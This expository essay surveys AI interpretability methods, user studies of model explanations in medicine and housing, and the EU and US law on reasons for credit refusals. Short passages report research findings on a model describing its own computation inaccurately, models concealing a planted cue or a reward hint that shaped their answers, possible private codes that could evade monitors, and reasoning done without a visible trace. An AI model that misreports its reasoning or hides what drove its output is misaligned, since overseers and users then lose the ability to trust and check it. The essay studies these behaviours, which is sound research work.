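For "high blood pressure", the numerator is 42 and the denominator is $\sqrt{21.2 \times 120} \approx 50.4$, so the score is 0.83. For "blood pressure, high or not", the numerator is 48 and the denominator is the same, so the score is 0.95. The second label is better because the unit also responds to a normal reading.

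Without the last row, both labels would make the same predictions and score 0.99. A doctor who relied on the first label would then take an active unit to mean that the patient's pressure was dangerous. How informative a high score is therefore depends on the test texts, which need to include near misses. Besides correlation, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions by detection and by input synthesis, which involves writing new text to activate the neuron.

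### Changing the activation

Even a perfect score only shows what activates a part of the model. A label based on inputs can completely miss how that part affects the output.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 contributes the word "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. The neuron adds the same name in both cases, but someone who looked only at the inputs might call it polysemantic, because passwords and Gospels seem unrelated.

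Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens to read a neuron's contribution. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the lens as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. The lens uses slopes averaged over many positions in text. Some positions add noise, and an improved version of the lens works mostly by discarding them.

A more direct test is to change the activation and watch the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they turned down the features they had labelled "Texas" and turned up the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". They had settled the labels before measuring any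 effects, so they couldn't adjust a label to fit the result.

This is strong evidence that the "Texas" label is right about the features' role, and it resembles the misrepresentation test that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt. But a failed intervention does not always mean the label is wrong. When the same model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the model began the line ending in that word. Changing these features altered the final word only when researchers made the change there, so someone who tried any other token would have concluded that the features did nothing. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) also reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer behaviour, so an accurately labelled feature may have little influence.

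Some of Lindsey and colleagues' predictions about effects in the earlier layers are trivially correct, because their procedure holds activations there at chosen values. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### A diagnosis traced through features

Lindsey and colleagues trace how a model produces a whole answer by building a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the original neurons. They draw an "attribution graph" of the features that contributed to the answer and how they influenced one another. The replacement does not match the original exactly, so the graph includes error terms for the difference, which nobody can label. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so researchers have to test it by intervening in the original.

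One prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances". Its next most likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

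The word "preeclampsia" was not in the prompt, but features that respond to the word and to discussions of the condition were active. In the graph, their strongest input came from the pregnancy, followed by the blood pressure, and the other symptoms contributed less. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, a competing diagnosis, were also active.

When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the competing diagnosis. So a doctor could receive this account: "The model suggested asking about her vision because it represented preeclampsia, mainly on the basis of her pregnancy and blood pressure." Every term is medical apart from "represented". The experiment supports the step from preeclampsia to vision, while the ranking of pregnancy above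 blood pressure is based on the graph.

The model's written rationale also named preeclampsia, so it agreed with the internals on the main point. Other cases are harder to explain. For a man of 45 with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The swelling and breathlessness fed into features for heart failure, as a doctor would expect. But the features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms. The account therefore doesn't fully explain why the model suggested asking about chest pain, which is what a doctor would most want to know.

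Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they published cases where the method succeeded. The preeclampsia prompt was also a textbook case with one obvious diagnosis. This example shows that a language model can reach a medical answer through steps that have medical names, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

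### Two accounts of 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95 when asked to add 36 and 59. When asked how, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

In the attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths instead of such a sequence. In the approximate path, features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digit, and in it a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

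The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses it outside arithmetic exercises. It was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Counting 36 years from 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The last digit changed from 5 to 8, as the labels imply. The example also shows that the label "solving addition problems" would have been too narrow, although it would have predicted the activations perfectly on a test made up of sums.

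The schoolbook account of carrying and "the total is near 92 and ends in 5" both pass the vocabulary test, since they use only terms from arithmetic, but only the second is true of the model. Like the factors of 391, the carrying method shows that the answer is right, and it would be the better reply to a child learning to add. But it would mislead someone deciding whether to trust the model with longer numbers, because carrying works for numbers of any length, while a rough estimate combined with a memorised last digit might not.

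Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it developed its ability to add separately, and nothing in training required its explanations to match its method.

### Training a model to describe its own internals

Developers could try to make them agree by training the model on explanations that researchers have checked against its internals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with three sorts of question:

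- What kind of text activates this feature?
- If we copy an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of", does the output change, and to what?
- If we remove part of the prompt, such as a cue that suggests answer B, does the answer change, and to what?

The correct answers came from existing methods. The researchers used published feature labels for the first question and ran the experiment for the other two. They then trained several "explainer" models to give the answers directly. For a question about a feature, the explainer receives the feature's direction as if it were a word in the prompt.

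Li and colleagues tested whether a model can explain its own internals better than other models can, an ability they call privileged access. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, and one of the explainers was a copy of it. The table gives results for describing features that the explainers had not seen in training, and for describing whole activations, which were a new kind of input. A language model judged how well the descriptions matched the published labels. The right-hand column shows the simulator's correlation, multiplied by 100.

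| Explainer | Match with published labels | Correlation on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the model under study) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier relative) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (larger, after an extra alignment step) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (from another developer) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Reusing the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

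On whole activations, the copy clearly beat the unrelated model and the much larger one. But the earlier relative did just as well as the copy, which suggests that the advantage comes from having similar internals rather than any special self-knowledge. Li and colleagues find that explainers do better the more their activations resemble the target's. They also report an advantage for self-explanation on the other two questions. With 0.8 percent of the training examples, the method matched what the most-similar-feature method achieved with all of them.

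On the unseen features, the explainer's descriptions reached a correlation of about 0.45 with the simulator, slightly above the 0.43 of the published labels, so the explainer did more than memorise the wording of its training labels. A correlation of 0.45 is still low, and far below that of either label in the blood-pressure example. If the published labels share a mistake, such as calling every blood-pressure feature "high blood pressure", the explainer will probably learn it too.

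The first question is also only about the label of a part. A correct answer would improve statement A to something like "a unit for high blood pressure was active", which still doesn't give the reason for a prediction. The third question is closer to what users want. In the planted-cue experiments, models often didn't mention a professor's remark that had influenced them. The statement "without the professor's remark, the answer would have been B" gives a reason in plain language, and anyone with access to the model can check it.

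### Turning activations into text

Training of this kind needs questions with known answers. *LatentQA*, an earlier method for answering open-ended questions about activations, also depends on activations paired with questions and answers. But for most activations, nobody knows the answers. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, explains that the company instead judges a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it.

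Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, set out the procedure. They make two copies of the language model. The first receives an activation $h$ and writes a description. The second receives only the description and produces a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$, while the second learns to reconstruct more accurately. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

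$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.9 from the mean and 0.27 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require a description to be true or readable, so the two copies could develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs carried the information. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

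The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description referred to a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training even as reconstruction improved, so a higher FVE doesn't guarantee a more truthful description.

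Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could count these errors by checking the descriptions against the input text, but that doesn't work for claims about what the model suspects or plans. To test those claims, the researchers edit the description, reconstruct an activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and add the difference to the model's own activation. For the couplet about the rabbit, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited other words to match. Claude Opus 4.6, the model used in this experiment, then stopped ending the line with "rabbit" about half the time, usually ending it with "mouse" or "house" instead.

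That edit might have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but a line of code above it showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit hadn't introduced any odd number.

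Descriptions can also be useful as leads. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, as though it were the user's real first language. The researchers therefore looked for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They found some, which gave them evidence for a cause that the descriptions had only suggested.

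### Neurons and monitors at the end of 2026

During 2026 several researchers returned to studying single neurons, which are parts of the model itself and so avoid the gap between a model and its replacement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and traced circuits through neurons alone. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of the apparent entanglement in InceptionV1, the image network in which Olah's team studied curve detectors, came from its architecture and from weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, at least 99 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

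Shone and Dunlap's November study supports part of this view for language models. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

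In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used such labels to detect harmful text. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the labels are informative, though a developer who only wants a good detector may be better off without them.

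Even when individual neurons are readable, an explanation built from them may still be long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs at each token to predict nearly as well as it does with all of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had an accurate label, explaining one prediction by a large model would involve far more neurons than explaining one by a small model, and someone would have to decide which to leave out.

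Anthropic has given up full decomposition as its main goal. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team now favours work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from reading that reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

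Lindsey thinks translating activations into text is a tractable approach, and Anthropic already builds monitors on it, but the team does not think these tools are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The error rates in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests are consistent with that view. Some false descriptions are acceptable in monitoring because an investigator can check each alarm by other means, but a patient given a description from these tools as the reason for a diagnosis would have no way to check it.

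### Chess concepts that have no name

All these methods label a model's parts with words that people already have. But a model might rely on a concept that nobody has named, and then even the best available label would be wrong or too vague. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

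AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues assume that it prefers one continuation to another because of some concept, and look for a direction $v$ that captures the difference:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ are the network's activations along the continuation it selected, and $z_t^{-}$ are those along a worse one. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries, keeps the direction simple. For a concept to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

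Most directions found this way are useless to anyone else, so the researchers tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves in the relevant positions. They trained this student on example positions and tested it on others, using random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. This test removed 97.6 percent of the directions. The researchers then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because activations from human games could represent them as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 directions would pass both tests.

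The researchers did not try to name the remaining concepts. They tested four top grandmasters on chess positions that illustrated the concepts, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them again. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fighting is, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side.

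Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles, and a grandmaster can describe the queen's retreat after seeing it. The concepts are "unnamed" only in the sense that players had no term for the pattern that connects this position with the others.

Even so, the result is a problem for a strict vocabulary test, which would reject these concepts because chess has no terms for them. Renftle and colleagues would also consider them impossible to translate, yet the grandmasters learned to use them from examples. It would be better to require that the recipient can learn to use the concept, whether through an existing word, a new one or a set of examples. The grandmasters' success on the test positions is evidence that they met this requirement, although they could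 have chosen AlphaZero's move without knowing why AlphaZero chose it.

It is still reasonable to require that an explanation use existing terms when the recipient has little time. Suppose the hospital's network relied on a pattern in patients' records that no doctor had named. A cardiologist might learn to recognise the pattern from 20 typical patients, and might eventually name it. The patient with a score of 2.1 doesn't have time to learn it before deciding on treatment, so for them a reference to the pattern would still be a hint.

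Medicine also offers no quick way to test whether a new concept is worth learning. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ground truth is much easier to validate in chess than in science or medicine. If AlphaZero relied on a bad concept, it would lose games. A cardiologist who learned a network's pattern from examples might be learning to recognise an early form of heart disease, or only the habits of the clinic that supplied the records.

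## What users can do with each kind of information, and what the law requires

The chess study judged AlphaZero's concepts by what grandmasters could do after learning them. Researchers can test a rule, a list of weights or a heatmap in the same way, by comparing how well some people do a task with it and how well others do without it. The results have often surprised the researchers.

### Testing people on new cases

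In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) define the comprehensibility of a program's learned rule for a group of people as the average accuracy with which they classify new cases after studying the rule briefly and without looking at it again. The measure is based on school comprehension tests, in which children read a passage and are scored on the share of questions about it that they answer correctly.

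This idea goes back to Donald Michie, an early machine learning researcher, who proposed three standards for learning systems in 1988. A weak learner gets more accurate with more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then does better than someone who studied only the data. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the third standard makes explanation an empirical question.

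To see whether any program met it, Muggleton and colleagues invented a small chemistry domain and tested 43 students of cognitive science. The hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent", which links two people through a third. Of the 22 students who first saw only examples, 13 tried to write down the rule and one succeeded. The 21 students in the other group answered an average of 1.76 out of 7 questions correctly. After they saw the rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the examples, their average rose to 5.24.

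Some of that improvement could come from practice, but the remaining 21 students got the rules straight away and still averaged 4.33. The low first score probably makes the gain in understanding look larger than it was, though. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing those would have earned 2.5 points on average, and many students probably declined to guess the first time.

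The chemistry was fictional, so none of the students had any background in it, yet most could apply the rule. This is further evidence that people can use an account whose terms are new to them. Familiar terms do help. In another experiment, 78 students studied short programs that defined family relations without naming them. The 32 who recognised one relation as "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of 7 on it, while those who gave it a wrong name averaged 3.08. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that the influence may run the other way, because people who understand a program are better able to name it.

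In these experiments the rule was the model, so anyone who understood the rule also understood the model. Statement C ("The model rates patients over 60 with pressure above 160 as high risk") describes a neural network, so cardiologists who had studied C could apply it correctly to new patients and still be wrong about how the network rates those patients. We would have to score their answers against the network's ratings, and even a high score would not prove that the network uses blood pressure.

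Learned rules can also make people worse at a task. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes earlier experiments in which explanations helped or harmed comprehension depending on how complex the rule was to read and carry out.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried having language models write the explanations. They wanted to teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. If the fault could be in any of eight places, a test that divides them four and four always eliminates half, while a test that divides them one and seven usually eliminates only one. The researchers scored each choice by its binary entropy,

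$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of places in the smaller group. A four-four split has an entropy of 1, a two-six split 0.81 and a one-seven split 0.54.

The analysis covered 144 people. Of these, 40 learned from practice problems with feedback, 62 also read explanations that language models had written from learned rules, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related tasks. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done best on their first problem, the experts' explanations helped with circuits but the longer ones from language models did not.

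Three language models judged the explanations, and two of them had also written explanations for the study. They rated the machine-written explanations higher than hand-made templates, including templates that had successfully taught people in earlier studies. These ratings did not predict what people learned. A developer who uses a language model to grade explanations may therefore be selecting for thoroughness when readers need something short.

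### Seeing a model's weights

The largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), reports four experiments on apartment prices with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants saw the same New York apartments and the same predictions from a linear model. The model had either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The first experiment, with 1,250 participants, also included a group with no model.

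The visible weights showed completely and accurately how the model reached each price. Kovalerchuk and colleagues would call them a quasi-explanation because the model adds up different kinds of things, although every contribution was in dollars, a unit buyers and sellers use.

For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions best, but their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Participants would have done better to follow the model on typical apartments, where it was more accurate than they were.

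The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see that figure corrected the prediction less than people who saw a black box, although one would expect the figure to help them notice the problem. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 other people and prices one tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants, and got the same result.

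In the first two experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw all eight of the model's weights did worst at guessing its predictions, and their own estimates of apartment prices were also less accurate. In later experiments, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. People also corrected errors better when they had estimated the prices themselves before seeing the model. The researchers infer that the weights overloaded people, who then overlooked the unusual apartment.

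The same true information therefore helped participants predict the model's output but made it harder for them to judge whether that output was right. The participants were members of the public who spent a short time with an unfamiliar model, and an estate agent who used it every day might learn to do both. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that information which helps people predict a model will also help them catch its mistakes.

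### Heatmaps in front of doctors

A heatmap leaves more of the interpretation to its viewers. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, divide this process into three steps. Viewers first perceive the colours, then work out what the colours stand for, and finally draw a conclusion about the model. With the photograph of the boat, they see a red patch, understand that red marks important pixels, and conclude that the network recognised the mast. Drawing that conclusion requires knowledge of the model, its data and the method that made the heatmap, which a sailor who can name the mast may not have.

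Labarta and colleagues showed 455 people 16 images with heatmaps and asked whether the network had classified each image correctly. Participants were right 51.4 percent of the time, about the same as chance, but their average confidence was 73 percent. The colour scheme made no significant difference to accuracy, but it did affect how people experienced the task. A scheme designed for colour-blind viewers widened the gap in confidence between people with and without visual impairments. Viewers seem to have had trouble with the last step, where better colours can't help. Everyone saw a heatmap, so the study can't show whether people would have done better or worse without one. It also did not separate the effects of hard-to-read heatmaps from those of unfaithful ones.

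Doctors know much more about X-rays than the public does about image networks. A trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in 2023, tested whether this knowledge lets doctors use heatmaps to catch a bad model. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that each clinician saw nine cases of acute respiratory failure, six of them with an AI prediction. The clinicians had to decide whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

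The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time without AI. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when shown with a heatmap. The researchers trained other models to be biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps did not restore it.

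The heatmaps for the model biased by age highlighted bones instead of lungs. This reflected the flaw, because the model was using low bone density as a sign of age. But a clinician had to infer from the highlighted bones that the model was estimating age, and then that it tended to predict pneumonia in old people. A sentence in the style of statement C, such as "The model rates patients of 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia", would have made these inferences unnecessary. The trial did not include such a sentence, so whether it would have helped is unknown. Jabbour says the problem is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

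Other evidence suggests that heatmaps add little to a good prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also had a saliency map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant.

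The same review reports an experiment on 118 people without medical expertise. It compared two attribution methods with counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different output. People who saw the counterfactual images scored higher on measures of understanding, trust and satisfaction. Trust and satisfaction are weak evidence that the images helped, since people can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help them.

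### Reasons in medical language

Language models can give doctors written reasons, so doctors don't have to work out what a coloured patch means. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

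Radiologists who got step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a bare diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who got the list. Reasons in domain terms seem to have clearly helped, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that they help doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

But GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasons and in 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis, so the radiologists who saw its reasons also got better advice on average. To separate the two effects, the researchers used a statistical model that controlled for whether the advice was correct, and the step-by-step group still scored higher. When they used only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the scores were 94.0 percent with reasons and 89.6 percent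 with only a diagnosis, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This comparison excludes the cases where the format of the advice could have mattered most, so it doesn't settle the question either.

The claim about catching errors has weaker support. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons adopted its diagnosis in about 30 percent of assessments, compared with 25 to 31 percent for those who saw only a diagnosis, so the reasons did not make them noticeably more sceptical. Those who saw the ranked list adopted a wrong first choice in 63 to 80 percent of assessments, although the list was also in medical language. Whether the explanation was correct had only a limited effect on how often radiologists followed the advice.

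The more recent studies mostly agree with the earlier ones that a good prediction helps, an explanation sometimes adds a little, and people are poor at using explanations to detect mistakes. None of these studies gave one group weights or heatmaps and another group true reasons in domain terms for the same model and cases. That would be the most direct test of whether an explanation is more useful than a hint.

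### What data scientists ask for

People who build models may want more than technical information. For *How to explain it to data scientists?*, Degen, Min and Nagaraja interviewed 12 data scientists at Siemens, the German industrial company, about an imagined system that would build machine-learning models and keep them working. The interviewees wanted information about the field where people use the model, the computers it runs on, and the model and its data.

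Suppose a network inspects circuit boards in a factory and its accuracy falls every Monday morning. Its activations might show that something has changed, but the cause could be the lighting over the conveyor belt, a new version of the operating system, or a new kind of board that was not in the training data. An engineer who saw only the activations would have a hint, but would need to know about the factory to explain the fall. Degen and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that AI specialists wanted this information too.

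The interviewees also preferred a causal story that went from the circumstances to the symptom, its cause and the remedy, with the details available underneath. They ranked five purposes of an explanation, and understanding why the system had selected an outcome came first on average, ahead of comparing outcomes, checking accuracy, predicting how well the outcome would work, and trusting it. But one said, "I don't care why it works if it works".

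Degen and colleagues used the same 12 people to improve their design and then to evaluate it, which probably made the evaluation more favourable. They also recorded what information the participants said they needed, but not how they used it. The apartment experiments are a reason to be careful about relying on such statements, because people there might well have asked to see all eight weights.

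### A useful account can be false

Even a perfect result in a test of users would not show whether an explanation was true of the model. The radiologists were scored on whether they named the right disease. Suppose GPT-4 had recognised a tumour from one feature of a scan and then written a textbook argument based on other features. The argument could still remind a radiologist of the right considerations and improve the diagnosis. It would be useful in the same way as statement D ("Sustained high pressure damages arteries"), however the model had recognised the tumour.

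In the opposite case, the biased X-ray model's heatmaps pointed to something the model used, but the clinicians gained little from them. So researchers need to check separately whether an account is faithful and whether people can use it.

Laws on automated credit decisions also require the reasons given for a refusal to be both clear and accurate. A person who has been refused credit needs to understand what actually led to the refusal in order to act on it.

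### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The customer asked what the assessment was based on.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide this information, and a federal court found that the agency had not given enough. When the customer tried to enforce that ruling, the Vienna city authorities refused, saying the agency had already done what the law required. The customer went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked the EU's Court of Justice what the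 right requires.

On 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22, the Court held that the person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. One purpose of this right is to let people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

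For this reason, the Court ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step in the automated decision is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A company therefore cannot meet its duty by providing the complete calculation that Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher count as an explanation. The Court was deciding what a company owes to a person who may have no training in statistics, not what an explanation is in philosophy.

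The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. An agency could say, for example, "With a yearly income of 50,000 euros instead of 45,000, you would have passed." Like statement C, and unlike statement B ("Systolic pressure added 0.8 to the score"), this gives a point at which the output changes.

Companies often object that their scoring methods are trade secrets. Under the judgment, they must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved.

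The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A patient whose doctor weighs the network's score against other evidence may therefore not be covered. But a company can't always avoid the duty by leaving the final step to someone else. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

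### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has a narrower rule that covers credit, whether or not a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards is not specific enough.

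The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, which is a requirement of faithfulness. In the commentary's example, the lender must disclose the age of the applicant's car if that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Kovalerchuk and colleagues would not call a model "explained" until an expert accepted its reasons as sensible, but the American rule requires the actual reason whether or not it seems sensible. This gives the applicant the chance to object to it.

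A lender with a scoring system still has to decide which factors were the principal reasons. The commentary allows several methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. Suppose that a fictional lender requires 90 points:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
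|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 42 | 55 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 20 | 22 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 60 | 92 | 110 |

The applicant's largest gap is 15 points, on length of residence, when compared with people who just passed, but 25 points, on payment history, when compared with all applicants. Both reasons are correct because the reason depends on the comparison, just as the heart-attack patient's blood pressure contributed 0.8 or 1.04 depending on the reference patient. The lender could reduce the problem by giving both reasons, since the rule does not limit it to one.

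The notice can also be very brief. According to the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. In Sheh and Monteath's terms, this identifies an attribute but doesn't say how the model used it. An applicant could guess that the period was too short, but not how many more years they would need. They would learn more from the information about changes in the data that the Court of Justice suggested. Both laws therefore require disclosure of the factors actually used, but the European one requires more help in understanding them.

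The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for the regulation, applied these duties to complex algorithms in guidance from 2022 and 2023. It said a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by saying its model is too complicated to understand, or tick the nearest reason on the agency's sample form if the real reason was something else.

In May 2025 the agency withdrew dozens of guidance documents on many subjects. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation, which withdrawing guidance does not change. A lender would risk breaking the rule if it had a language model write plausible reasons for each refusal without checking them against the scoring model, even if every applicant understood those reasons.
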